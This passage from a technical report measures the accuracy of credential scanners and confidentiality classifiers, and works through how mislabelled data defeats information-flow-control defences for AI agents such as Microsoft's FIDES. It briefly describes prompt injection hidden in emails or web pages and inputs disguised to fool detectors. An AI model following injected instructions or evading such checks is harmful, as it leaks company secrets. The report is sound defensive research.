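(The 15 false alarms imply one more harmless table than the paper describes.) Without the rules, every model found all nine sensitive tables but also flagged many harmless ones. The rules reduced false alarms for four of the five models, most for GPT-4o-mini. Gemma 3 12B did slightly worse with the rules, and Qwen3 8B started to miss sensitive tables, although Telkamp and Hulsebos describe the improvement as consistent.

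Finding all nine is weak evidence of high recall. A detector that misses one sensitive table in four would still find all nine about once in 13 attempts. The nine tables were also synthetic, though experts helped make them realistic, while all the harmless ones were real. A model might therefore have responded partly to that difference. The test shows that written rules can reduce false alarms, but it is too small to give a company an error rate.

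Many of the remaining false alarms were borderline tables that the experts considered harmless but Qwen rated as moderately sensitive, so a company would have to set its own rules for such cases.

### Credentials in source code

Programmers sometimes write credentials, such as passwords, access keys and private encryption keys, directly into source code. An agent that sends such a file outside the company could give a stranger access to the company's systems. Secret scanners look for credentials by matching patterns and often by measuring entropy, which is how unpredictable a string's characters are. A machine-generated key usually has higher entropy than an ordinary word.

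*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023), the first broad comparison, tested nine scanners on 818 public repositories (project folders with their full history). Two people had already labelled 97,479 suspicious strings from these repositories and found 15,084 real credentials. No scanner combined high precision with high recall. GitHub's scanner had a precision of 75% but found 36% of the distinct credentials. Gitleaks, a free scanner, found 88% with a precision of 46%. SpectralOps found 67% but raised 1.5 million alerts, of which fewer than 5,000 were correct.

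These recall figures count a credential as found if the scanner reported it anywhere in the repository. When Basak and colleagues required the scanner to report every copy at its exact location, recall for GitHub's scanner fell from 36% to 3%. The 36% figure is relevant if a company blocks a whole repository after one find, but the 3% figure is closer to what the company needs if an agent opens files one at a time.

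Many of the errors had simple causes. One scanner flagged any name that ended in "key" or "token", including "testkey". Another gave the phrase "ThisIsAReallyLongString" a higher entropy than a jumble of letters and digits. A third skipped web pages to avoid false alarms, although web pages were among the file types with the most credentials.

More recent audits show that false alarms are still common. In *Argus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the scanner TruffleHog on a large sample of public repositories and had two security specialists check 2,000 of its alerts. Fewer than 3.4% were real leaks. Most of the others were default values, placeholders, debugging information or repetitive strings.

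Scores for the same scanner also vary widely between tests, as Gitleaks shows:

| Test | Material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basak and colleagues | 818 GitHub repositories | 46% | 88% |
| Wang and colleagues | 97 cases from TruffleHog's alerts | 79% | 46% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Files from three platforms | 27% | About 60% |
| *Boundary-Mutation Testing* | 400 planted credentials | 100% | 80% |

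The third row comes from *Hey, Your Secrets Leaked! Detecting and Characterizing Secret Leakage in the Wild* by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, who collected 1.8 million files from GitHub, the Python package library PyPI and small programs inside the Chinese app WeChat. The recall in that row is calculated from the reported precision and F1 score. Gitleaks had a precision of 61% on the GitHub files alone, so much of its imprecision came from the other two platforms.

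The last row shows why tests with planted credentials are a poor measure of false alarms. Gitleaks raised no false alarms in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026), but more than half of its alerts in the 818 real repositories were wrong. The design of a planted test also affects recall. TruffleHog found none of the planted Amazon access keys when each was alone in a file, but found all of them when the file also contained the matching secret key, as real files often do.

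Hand-checked tests tend to overstate recall, because people cannot read millions of lines of code and usually label only the strings that existing scanners or patterns have picked out. A credential that none of these tools finds is never counted as a miss. Zhou and colleagues report that the strings in the 818-repository collection were picked out with Gitleaks and TruffleHog, which may help to explain Gitleaks' recall of 88%. In the 97 cases that TruffleHog had picked out, Gitleaks' recall was only 46%.

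Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, reduced this bias by building an answer key of 194 credentials without using the scanners under test. The credentials came from one organisation's web applications. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted candidates from the code that the applications send to a user's browser, GPT-5.5 checked them, and human analysts reviewed the results and added 27 credentials that the model had missed. None of the nine scanners found any of those 27 (13.9% of the total), so an answer key based on the scanners' results would have left them out. The best scanner that only reads the code found 36.6% of all 194, and the best that also takes account of how the code runs found 77.8%. The results come from a single organisation, and Gorijala developed the leading scanner himself.

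### Language models as a second check

Because most alerts are wrong, several teams have added a language model to reject false ones, much as Telkamp and Hulsebos did for columns. Wang and colleagues' system checks a suspicious string for placeholders, then reads the surrounding text, then looks at how the rest of the project uses the file. On the 97 cases, it reached 96% precision and 95% recall, compared with 72% and 93% for GPT-4o alone.

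*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,000 strings from the 818 repositories. Half of the strings were real credentials. Given a few examples, GPT-4o had a precision of 93% and a recall of 95%. A small Llama model with further training did better, missing 37 of the 1,500 credentials and raising four false alarms. It took 0.19 seconds per string on a single graphics card, which is fast enough to check a file while an agent waits.

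Real alerts contain far fewer credentials than this balanced test. The following figures assume that each model's recall and false-positive rate stay the same while the share of real credentials changes:

| Share of strings that are real credentials | GPT-4o's precision | Trained Llama's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 93% | 99.7% |
| 15%, as in the full collection | 71% | 98% |
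| 3.4%, as in TruffleHog's alerts | 33% | 93% |

GPT-4o would still remove most of the false alarms, but two of every three remaining alerts could be wrong. The Llama model's results are probably too good because only 4,457 of the collection's 15,084 credentials are distinct, so a random split would put copies of many credentials in both the training and test sets. However, some of the 37 misses were disagreements about the labels, such as whether a public key is sensitive.

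*Rare Not Random*, by Rice, describes a better filter that does not need a large model, built for Betterleaks, his successor to Gitleaks. It counts how many tokens a language model's tokeniser needs for a string. Familiar words become a few long tokens, while a random key breaks into many short ones. Rice tested the filter on Samsung's *CredData*, a collection of suspicious lines from open-source projects that people had reviewed by hand. Recall rose from 69% with the older entropy filter to 87%, and precision from 89% to 91%. The new filter still performs poorly on passwords made of ordinary words. Rice was testing his own product with his own scoring program, and he thinks some labels in the collection are wrong.

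Most of these results come from public code, whose developers knew that strangers could read it. Zhou and colleagues also ran their scanner, KeySentinel, on an IT company's private code. On their public files, KeySentinel had a precision of 91% and a recall of 82%. In the company's code, it reported 858 credentials in 256 of 107,625 files. The researchers asked developers about 104 of the reported credentials, and 38 were valid. The other 66 may have included expired credentials as well as false alarms.

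Even if all these alerts had been wrong, blocking the flagged files would have kept an agent from only 0.24% of the company's code. Low precision does little harm to an agent's work when a detector flags so few files. But the developers reviewed only credentials that KeySentinel had reported, so their answers can't be used to estimate how many it missed in the other 107,369 files.

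## Tests on confidential documents that contain no fixed pattern

A password in source code usually looks different from the text around it, but a merger plan or a lawyer's advice may consist entirely of ordinary sentences, like the memo with the negotiated price in the supply-contract example. Finding such documents is a task for trained classifiers and prompted language models.

Companies do not publish their confidential documents, so researchers test these detectors on private documents that later became public. The main collections are leaked diplomatic cables, White House files that archivists have opened to the public, and the Enron emails, which came out during an investigation into the company's collapse.

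### Diplomatic cables

Hart, Manadhata and Johnson built an early classifier for confidential company documents. Their *Text Classification for Data Loss Prevention* (2011) reports that it missed fewer than 3% of the sensitive documents and that fewer than 1% of its flags were wrong. They took several of their collections from real leaks, so *Automated Big Text Security Classification* (2016) overstates the case against them when it objects that earlier studies, including theirs, made up "sensitive documents" from public articles, tweets and forums. But leaked documents are also problematic, because many of them contain their secrecy markings in the text.

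In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) measured how much these markings help a classifier. They collected US diplomatic cables from WikiLeaks, each with the classification an official gave it when it was written. They counted cables marked Limited Official Use, Confidential or Secret as sensitive, and unclassified ones as harmless. Their collection, Strategic 16K, has 8,387 sensitive cables and 7,613 harmless ones.

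Many of the original cables stated their classification in a sentence or began a paragraph with a code such as "(S)" for secret. A simple classifier that weighs individual words was 99% accurate on this raw text, but 86% accurate on the 16,000 cables from which Zainab and colleagues had removed the markings. A company could similarly overestimate a classifier's accuracy if it tested the classifier on contracts stamped "Confidential" and then used it on files without a stamp. Zainab and colleagues point out that Hart and colleagues do not describe removing such markings, so the markings may partly explain the low error rates Hart and colleagues report.

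The best of the six models on the cleaned text was BERT, a language model from 2018 that Zainab and colleagues trained further on the cables. It had a recall of 86.7% and a precision of 92.2%. Just over half of the test cables are sensitive, though, which makes the precision look better than it would be in most companies. The false-positive rate follows from the published figures:

1. BERT found 86.66% of the 8,387 sensitive cables, or about 7,268.
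2. These correct finds were 92.21% of its flags, so it also raised about 614 false alarms.
3. The false alarms were 8.1% of the 7,613 harmless cables.

In the company with 100,000 files, of which 4% are sensitive, the same rates would give 3,466 correct finds and about 7,740 false alarms, so precision would fall from 92% to 31%. The table shows the same calculation for the simple classifier and a newer system.

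| Detector | Recall | Precision in the test | False-positive rate | Precision at 4% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple word-based classifier | 86.4% | 87.3% | 13.9% | 21% |
| BERT | 86.7% | 92.2% | 8.1% | 31% |
| Newer system | 93.5% | 90.3% | 11.1% | 26% |

Zainab, Khan and colleagues (2026) built the newer system, described in *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification*, because BERT had processed only the first 256 tokens of each cable. The median sensitive cable is 276 words long, so BERT missed the end of more than half of the sensitive cables. The newer system processes the first and last 256 tokens and combines BERT with a related model. If its classification of a long cable differs from the result of a cruder check of the whole text, a small language model examines the disagreement.

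This last step was used for only 289 cables, but Zainab and colleagues credit it with raising recall from 92.0% to 93.5%. In a separate run, it corrected errors in 90 cables and introduced errors in six, which could have raised recall by at most 1.1 points. Some of the reported 1.5-point gain may therefore be variation between runs.

In the 100,000-file company, the newer system would find about 280 more sensitive files than BERT and raise about 2,900 more false alarms. The company could not easily catch the errors by having staff review the files the system was least sure about. Before the language model's step, the system made 1,484 errors on the 16,000 cables, and its confidence in these was usually high and often in the same range as for its correct answers.

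Recall at this level is still above the minimum set for some commercial products. Forcepoint's *Accuracy of machine learning*, part of the documentation for its data loss prevention software, states that a custom classifier fails if its recall is below 70%. The exact standard is unclear because the page defines recall as correct finds divided by errors of both kinds, which is not the usual formula.

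A company's own results could be worse than those on the cables. The median harmless cable has 64 words, and longer harmless files would contain more text that a classifier could mistake for sensitive content. Zainab and colleagues note that cables often begin or end with the reasons for their classification. If some of this text remained after the cleaning, the models had a clue that few merger plans contain. The clue is probably weak, since no classification terms are among the 15 most distinctive words for either class.

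Other government records have proved harder to classify. *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) summarises earlier tests in which classifiers searched UK records for personal information and for passages that could damage international relations. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless documents correctly left unflagged, was 0.71 in one test and 0.73 in another. Guessing would score 0.5, and BERT's balanced accuracy on the cables works out at 0.89.

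McDonald and colleagues also describe a 2016 study of US cables by Souza and colleagues, whose classifier used the sender and recipient as well as the text. Its highest F1 score, 0.92, came from separating unclassified cables from confidential and secret ones. The score was lower in every comparison that included Limited Official Use cables. Documents near the boundary between sensitive and non-sensitive are harder to classify, and a company that wants to protect ordinary internal papers will have many of them.

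### Advice given before a decision

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, agencies may withhold internal advice and opinions that came before a decision. This "deliberative process privilege" covers text much like a company's strategy papers. Agencies must release any other parts of the document that they can reasonably separate.

In *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, Baron, Sayed and Oard (2020) built a test collection from the files of Elena Kagan and Cynthia Rice, who advised President Clinton on domestic policy. Baron, a lawyer who specialises in information law, labelled each paragraph as protected or not. Before he began, he chose a dozen keywords, such as "recommendation", "proposal" and "candid". In Kagan's files, a search for these words found only 32% of the protected paragraphs, and about half the paragraphs it returned were not protected.

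Classifiers trained on his labels did better, but their accuracy depended on whose files they were trained on. On Rice's files, the best F1 score was 0.71 when the training paragraphs also came from her files and 0.57 when they came from Kagan's, though both women worked in the same office. A company that trains a classifier on one department's papers could see a similar drop when it uses the classifier on another department's.

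Whether a paragraph is sensitive can also depend on the text around it. One protected paragraph describes a mathematics quiz that parents could download for their children. It contains only facts, but it belongs to a list that begins "The president could:", so it records an option the president had not yet chosen. A detector that reads only the paragraph cannot identify it as an option.

Branting, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Decision support for detecting sensitive text in government records*, avoided such cases by relabelling the collection sentence by sentence. They marked a sentence as "always deliberative" only if it expressed advice or opinion on its own. This made the task easier for software, but it also meant that missing the quiz no longer counted as an error.

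In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) tested prompted language models on these sentences and compared them with Branting and colleagues' classifiers. The hardest batch of files, K2, comes from Kagan's papers.

| Detector | Precision, all batches | Recall, all batches | Recall, K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 68% | 59% | 42% |
| BERT | 73% | 71% | 57% |
| Logistic regression | 62% | 72% | 60% |
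| Qwen3.5 9B | 54% | 80% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 76% | 83% |

The first three detectors are trained classifiers. For K2, Branting and colleagues trained them on other batches, while for the overall figures they mixed sentences from all the batches. Like K2, a company's new files would usually come from outside the training data, so the lower K2 figures are probably the better guide to what such classifiers would miss in those files.

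The prompts for the two language models asked whether a decision was still open and whether the sentence gave an opinion, and included five labelled examples that the model had previously got wrong. Qwen's overall recall was much lower, at 46%, when the prompt was a one-line question instead. Gemini's overall recall was highest with the one-line question, at 81%. Both are small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may do better. However, the White House files are public, and the models may have been trained on some of them, which could have improved their results.

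The higher recall came with many false alarms. The published figures imply that Qwen flagged about 27% of the harmless sentences. If its errors were independent, it would flag at least one sentence in 96% of harmless ten-sentence memos. Larooij and Graus value recall over precision because failing to redact a secret does more harm than suggesting a needless redaction. That priority suits an official who checks each suggestion, but an agent that stopped at every flagged sentence would get little done.

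Qwen did no better overall when a second copy reviewed the first copy's answer and a third settled disagreements. Precision rose from 71% to 77%, but recall fell from 46% to 40% because the reviewing copies too often marked confidential sentences as not confidential.

Larooij and Graus also looked for features that make deliberative sentences easy to recognise. Of the deliberative sentences that all eight versions of the prompt classified correctly, 85% contained a first-person word such as "we" and 75% contained a verb such as "could" or "should", compared with 35% and 17% of the easy harmless sentences. These words reflect how people write advice, but some advice lacks them. For example, one sentence labelled as deliberative is a plain instruction to give a federal agency "all primary civil authority" and set up a referral process.

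An agent's summary may remove these signs and keep the secret. "I think we should accept 4% less" might become "The acceptable reduction is 4%", which is just as damaging if it reaches the supplier. *Data loss prevention based on text classification in controlled environments* notes that researchers have rarely tested classifiers on sensitive content that someone has summarised, rewritten or pasted into another document. All the scores above come from original text, so they do not measure how well a check on outgoing mail would work.

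### Enron emails labelled by a model

Reading enough documents to build a large test takes a long time, so some researchers use software to extend human labels to more documents. McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald (2026), in *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information*, started with 1,702 Enron emails sorted by hand. They counted an email as sensitive if it was purely personal or was personal in a professional setting. One example, which contains no card number or similar identifier, asks for help with lobbying and mentions a campaigner's son who has diabetes.

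McKechnie and colleagues trained T5, a language model, on the hand-labelled emails. In cross-validation, it had a precision of 47% and a recall of 53%. They then used it to label 129,821 emails, and it marked 17,311 as sensitive. They scored other detectors against labels produced this way.

If T5 made errors at the same rate in the larger collection, only about 8,080 of the 17,311 emails labeled sensitive are actually sensitive, and another 7,140 sensitive emails are labeled harmless. A perfect detector would then differ from the answer key on thousands of emails and receive the scores in the last row of the table.

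| Detector | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on the extended labels | 60% | 76% | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression, trained on the extended labels | 45% | 71% | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, prompted | 21% | 33% | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted without examples | 17% | 14% | 0.52 |
| Perfect detector (calculated) | 53% | 47% | 0.70 |

The two trained classifiers scored higher than the perfect detector on balanced accuracy, presumably because they learned to repeat the labelling model's mistakes. The test mainly shows that one model can reproduce another's labels, although McKechnie and colleagues conclude that software can identify the sensitive emails effectively.

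The prompted language models did little better than guessing. Label errors can explain at most part of this, since a perfect detector would still have reached about 0.70. The models may have applied a different definition of "sensitive" from the one used for the labels, because an email can be personal without containing anything its author would mind others reading.

McKechnie and colleagues also used a language model to judge which emails were relevant to a search. They checked and found that its judgements ranked search engines in much the same order as people's did. They report no similar check for the extended sensitivity labels, although errors in those labels matter more to a company that wants to know what a detector would miss.

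### How far people agree

Hand-made labels are also uncertain when people disagree about what is confidential. Baron and colleagues measured this by asking a second lawyer with the same specialism to label K2 independently. The two lawyers judged 447 paragraphs:

| | Second lawyer: not protected | Second lawyer: protected |
|---|---|---|
| First lawyer: not protected | 212 | 69 |
| First lawyer: protected | 6 | 160 |

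They agreed on 372 paragraphs, or 83%, which gives a kappa of 0.67 after correcting for chance. The total seems to include about 100 email headers and signature blocks, which no lawyer would call protected. Without these, kappa would fall below 0.6. By comparison, the agreement score was 0.918 for the annotators who marked personal data in the scanned business pages and 0.25 for the people who checked REDACT's sensitivity tiers.

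In most of their disagreements, the second lawyer marked a paragraph as protected and the first did not. The second marked 229 paragraphs in total and the first 166. Many of the disputed paragraphs were in "talking points", which prepare an official for a public appearance. The law on whether the privilege covers talking points is unsettled, so more careful reading by the lawyers would not have resolved the question. The federal court in Washington took opposite views on it in two cases from 2018.

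McDonald and colleagues asked people to review real UK government records under laboratory conditions, sometimes with a classifier's predictions and sometimes without. When the predictions were always right, the reviewers' balanced accuracy was 60% higher than when they had none. Balanced accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the unaided reviewers scored at most about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Professional reviewers who know the subject may do better, but this result gives little reason to treat unaided human judgement as a reliable standard.

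When the reviewers had predictions from a simulated classifier with a balanced accuracy of 0.7, their score rose by 38% and they read 72% faster. A detector too inaccurate to control an agent by itself may still help the person who approves the agent's work.

The cables cannot show how often officials disagree about classification, because each one records a single decision. Officials do seem to classify too much. In the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, the US Congress cited the September 11 commission and others as having observed that overclassification interferes with information sharing. The act does not estimate how many documents are overclassified. If one in ten of the sensitive cables in Strategic 16K had never needed protection, a detector that judged every cable correctly would score a recall of 90%. BERT could raise its score by copying the officials' overclassification.

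Lawyers in civil cases face a similar task when they check documents for attorney-client privilege before handing them to the other side. McDonald and colleagues note that there has been little research on classifying privileged documents, although software for finding relevant documents is well established.

### What accuracy means when labels are disputed

The two lawyers' labels show how much recall and precision can depend on whose labels are treated as correct. If the second lawyer were tested as a detector against the first lawyer's labels, recall would be 96% and precision 70%. If they swapped roles, the first lawyer would have a recall of 70% and a precision of 96%. The second lawyer would look too cautious and the first too lax, even though both are experts applying the same law. The F1 score is 0.81 either way.

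Baron and colleagues' best classifier scored 0.82 on K2 when they trained and tested it on the second lawyer's labels, so it matched that lawyer about as well as the first lawyer did. The classifier had an advantage because paragraphs from the same documents could appear in both training and testing. A higher score might have meant only that the classifier had learned more of the second lawyer's habits, so it would not have shown that the classifier understood the privilege better than a lawyer does.

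People may disagree because nobody has given them clear rules, in which case written rules and examples would help them agree. The lawyers' next step supports this, since they met to discuss the 75 disputed paragraphs and agreed on every one. The first lawyer changed 60 labels and the second changed 15. By the labels they agreed on, the first lawyer had originally missed 58 of 222 protected paragraphs, or 26%.

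This discussion may also help explain why K2 was so hard for the trained classifiers. The first lawyer labelled all the other batches alone. If Branting and colleagues started from the agreed labels for K2, their classifiers may have learned a narrow standard from the other batches and been tested against a broader one. Some of the "missed" sentences would then reflect the change of standard.

Rules can help software as well. In the retrieve-then-detect test, written rules reduced false alarms for most of the language models. A definition and a few examples improved Qwen's results on the White House sentences.

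The lawyers' full agreement is weaker evidence about people than it seems. They agreed about paragraphs they had just discussed, and Baron and colleagues did not test whether they would agree more often on new ones. A third lawyer might have sided with the first on talking points. To simplify the task, the lawyers also did not consider whether releasing the text would foreseeably cause harm. Real reviewers must decide this, which requires knowing about current events and an agency's plans, so agreement in practice could be lower.

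A rule can also produce agreement by leaving out the difficult cases. Branting and colleagues' rule excludes text that is sensitive only because of its context, which probably makes labels more consistent, though they give no figure for agreement between annotators. At a company, a rule like this could exclude the price in the supply memo, because the same price is harmless in a published catalogue but confidential during a negotiation.

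For confidential documents with no fixed pattern, a detector's recall is the share it flags of the items that a particular person or group labeled sensitive under a particular rule. A recall of 87% means little without knowing who labeled the items and what rule they used. Two detectors tested against the same labels can still be compared, but a gap of a few percentage points may be smaller than the difference between two competent reviewers' labels.

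Unlike the two lawyers, who could not set the law on talking points, a company can decide for itself that unpublished prices are confidential. Once it writes that rule down, its reviewers have much less to disagree about, and a detector that fails to flag a memo containing such a price has made an error by the company's own standard.

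## Theory: what a wrong label does during an agent's run

A mislabeled memo containing an unpublished price can start to cause harm when an agent reads it, because the agent may copy the price into a summary, an email or another file. Information flow control gives each copy the original's label and checks that label before the copy leaves, so the copies are mislabeled too.

### How labels combine

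The simplest system has two labels, public and secret. Public data may go anywhere, while secret data may go only to places cleared for secrets. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter of their labels. Computer scientists call this the join and write it as ⊔:

- public ⊔ public = public
- public ⊔ secret = secret
- secret ⊔ secret = secret

A language model's output gets the join of the labels on everything in its input. If an agent reads a published price list and then a secret memo, its next message is labeled secret even if it uses only the price list. This rule is cautious, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes more precise label tracking through a language model as an open problem, because the model mixes all its inputs.

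The same rule works with more labels. If a company ranks its files as Public, Internal, Confidential and Highly Confidential, the join is the highest label in the input. A label can also be a list of the people who may read the data, and the join keeps only the people on every list. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a contract, and Ben, Chloe and David may read a memo, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

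As an agent reads more data during a run, the label on its context (everything its model has read so far) can only stay the same or get stricter.

### One task in FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues built FIDES at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Microsoft announced its release in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents, in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), and lists it as an experimental feature.

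FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. One records who may read it, and the other records whether it is trusted. The second label is there to guard against prompt injection, in which outsiders hide instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads.

One of the example tasks is to summarise three emails and send the summary to someone on Slack, a workplace chat service. Suppose Ana asks the agent to do this and send the summary to Ben. Ana and Ben can read all three emails, Chloe can also read one of them, and David can read a different one.

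1. Ana's request enters the context as trusted and public. The planner, the language model that chooses the agent's actions, reads it and calls the email tool.
2. The tool returns the emails with the label "untrusted" and their lists of readers. These labels are stricter than the context's, so FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
3. The planner asks a quarantined model, a second language model that cannot use tools, to summarise the variable. FIDES stores the summary in another variable and gives it the join of the emails' labels: untrusted, and readable only by Ana and Ben.
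4. The planner asks to send the summary to Ben. Before the Slack tool runs, FIDES checks that the decision to send came from a trusted context and that everyone who will receive the message may read it. Both checks pass, and the message goes out.

If one of the emails had been readable only by Ana and David, the join would have left Ana as the summary's only reader, and FIDES would have blocked the message to Ben. If the planner had read the emails itself, its whole context would have become untrusted, and the decision to send would have failed the check.

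A company can require an action to pass both checks or just one of them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) accepts either check for tools that send data out. This policy stops an attacker from stealing data, but it lets an agent with a trusted context send secret data to anyone, on the assumption that the user meant to share it. In the supply-contract example, the employee did ask the agent to email the supplier. If all the files the agent read were trusted, this policy would let it send the supplier a confidential price. A company that forbids sending confidential data has to require the check on readers every time.

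### Where the first labels come from

Every step in Ana's task depends on the labels that came with the emails. Costa and colleagues assume that data already has labels or that software can infer them from the data or its context. They treated an email's sender and recipients as its readers, although someone may have shared it more widely.

FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks that has no labels of its own. A field, such as the body of an email, was labeled untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels were based on knowing where the attacks were. No attack succeeded with the checks on, while 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent without them. This is good evidence that FIDES enforces correct labels, but the test included no wrong labels.

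Other systems get their labels in different ways. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to agents that type commands on a computer. It uses the label stored with each file, or a default chosen by the administrator if the file has none. Kim, Trampert and colleagues set the file labels for their office tasks themselves, according to what each task involved. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), whoever installs the agent sets a label for the data each tool returns, and the security analysis assumes these settings are trustworthy. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes tools on other companies' servers that send labels along with their results, so an agent's owner may depend on labels that somebody else assigned.

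Kolluri and colleagues state that their guarantee holds when "data is appropriately labeled and policies are correctly specified". Costa and colleagues mention that a system could run a classifier on a document and then relax its label, but they warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

### Why the guarantee depends on the labels

The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove is called explicit secrecy. Imagine two versions of a company's data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, whose public items are identical and whose secret items may differ. Let *g* be the combined effect of the agent's actions on the data. Explicit secrecy requires that

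if *d*₁ and *d*₂ have the same public items, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) also have the same public items.

In other words, if the agent takes the same actions, changing a secret cannot change anything that an outsider can see.

Suppose the supply contract allows a discount of 4% in one version and 6% in the other. If the contract is labeled secret, the public items match, so the email to the supplier must be the same in both versions and cannot contain the discount.

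Suppose a detector missed the contract, so it entered the system labeled public. The two versions then differ in a public item, so they don't meet the guarantee's condition. The agent can therefore email the discount to the supplier without breaking the guarantee. The summary gets a public label because all its inputs have one, and the check on the outgoing email passes because anyone may read public data. The software has worked correctly throughout, so it records no violation for an administrator to find later.

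The error can also outlast the run. Kim and colleagues' system stores labels with files so that the labels persist between sessions. If the agent saves its summary of the missed contract, the summary also gets a public label, and a different agent may send it months later. Correcting the contract's label later would not correct the summary's.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts data with an unknown label and assigns one only when a check needs it. The system then runs a "cast", an approved procedure for assigning labels, and blocks the action if no cast can assign one. The proof that this is as safe as labelling everything in advance assumes that every cast is sound, which means that its label is at least as strict as the correct one. A detector used as a cast would have to meet this standard, but in the company with 100,000 files, a detector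 with 90% recall would fail to meet it for 400 files. An unknown label is therefore safer in this system than a wrong public one.

Even when every label is right, explicit secrecy does not prevent outsiders from inferring secrets from the agent's choice of actions. If an agent emails the supplier only when a contract contains a penalty clause, the email reveals that the clause exists. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation because removing it would essentially prevent an agent from sending anything public after it had read a secret.

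### The chance of reading a missed file

In the 100,000-file example, 400 of the 94,480 unflagged files are sensitive, so the residual rate *q* is 0.42%. Suppose an agent may read only unflagged files and picks them at random. Each file is harmless with probability 1 − *q*, so *n* files are all harmless with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance of reading at least one missed sensitive file is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

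For 50 files this is 1 − 0.99577⁵⁰, or 19%, and for 200 files it is 57%.

The company can also start from the risk it is willing to accept. To keep the chance below 1% over 200 files, it needs *q* to be at most 1 − 0.99^(1/200), or 0.005%, which is about one file in 20,000. Solving the earlier formula for the residual rate gives the recall this requires:

*r* = 1 − *q*(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) / (*p*(1 − *q*))

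With a prevalence *p* of 4% and a false-positive rate *f* of 2%, the detector would have to find at least 99.88% of the sensitive files, so it could miss only four of the 4,000.

| Recall | Missed files | Chance of reading one in 50 files | Chance of reading one in 200 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 19% | 57% |
| 95% | 200 | 10% | 35% |
| 99% | 40 | 2.1% | 8.2% |
| 99.9% | 4 | 0.2% | 0.8% |

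Few detectors described in earlier sections come close to 99.9%. The combination of 13 detectors exceeded it on people's names in the cardiology letters, but only with many false alarms.

An agent that reads a missed file causes a leak only if it also sends something secret from the file to a person who should not have it, and many runs send nothing outside the company. The 19% is the share of runs in which the guarantee depends on at least one false label, whether or not data leaks.

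These figures also apply only when nobody is trying to fool the detector. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that attackers can search for inputs that look harmless to a model, so deliberate disguise would lower recall further.

### The chance of a false alarm

A similar formula applies to harmless files. Each one escapes a false alarm with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of at least one false alarm in *m* harmless files is

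1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ.

With a false-positive rate of 2%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% for 50 harmless files and 98% for 200. To bring that chance below 1% for 200 files, the company would need a false-positive rate of 0.005%, or no more than four false alarms among its 96,000 harmless files, compared with 1,920 now.

A false alarm also affects more of the run than a miss. Under the join, one wrong secret label makes everything after it secret, however many public files the agent reads. A wrong public label has no effect on the context if the agent also reads a file with a correct secret label.

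For this reason, the risk depends on whether the company keeps flagged files away from the agent or lets the agent read them and restricts what it sends. Suppose the agent reads 50 files drawn at random from all 100,000 and its context takes the join of their labels:

- In 94% of runs, it reads at least one flagged file, and its context becomes secret.
- In 1.1% of runs, it reads a missed sensitive file and no flagged one, so it could send the secret out.
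- In the remaining 5% or so, its context is public and contains only harmless files.

This company would have far fewer exposed runs than one whose agent reads only unflagged files (1.1% instead of 19%), but its agent could hardly ever send anything outside. A better detector would not help much, because 87% of these runs include a truly sensitive file.

A wrong secret label can also spread to other files. Kim and colleagues' system gives one final label to every file that a command creates or changes, including files the command wrote before it opened the file labeled secret. One false alarm can therefore restrict several files, and any agent that later reads them will inherit the restriction.

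### Why errors cluster

Both formulas assume that errors are independent and that the agent reads files at random, but neither assumption is likely to hold. Files made from the same template share the features that cause a detector's mistakes. One courier's tracking numbers may cause a false alarm on every invoice, and one form's layout may cause the detector to miss sensitive data in every copy. Errors also cluster by folder, because people store related files together and an archive may contain thousands of files that no detector has scanned. Agents tend to read related files, since a task usually concerns one project or customer.

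Suppose, as an extreme case of clustering, that the company keeps its unflagged files in about 472 folders of 200, and the 400 missed files fill two of these folders. An agent that reads one folder chosen at random has only a 0.4% chance of reading any missed files, compared with 57% if misses were independent, but if it reads any, it reads 200. The average number of missed files per run is 0.85 in both cases.

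If each file the agent reads has a probability *q* of being a sensitive file that the tool missed, the chance of reading at least one such file among *n* depends on how the errors are related. It ranges from *q*, if the errors always occur together, to *nq*, if they never do. For 200 files, the range is 0.42% to 85%. With a recall of 99.9%, the upper limit falls to 0.85%, so the risk would stay below 1% however the errors were related.

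This reasoning still requires the agent's files to be typical of the whole company. An agent in one department reads that department's files, and the prevalence there may be quite different. The table uses the two departments from the earlier example and assumes that the detector's recall and false-positive rate are the same everywhere:

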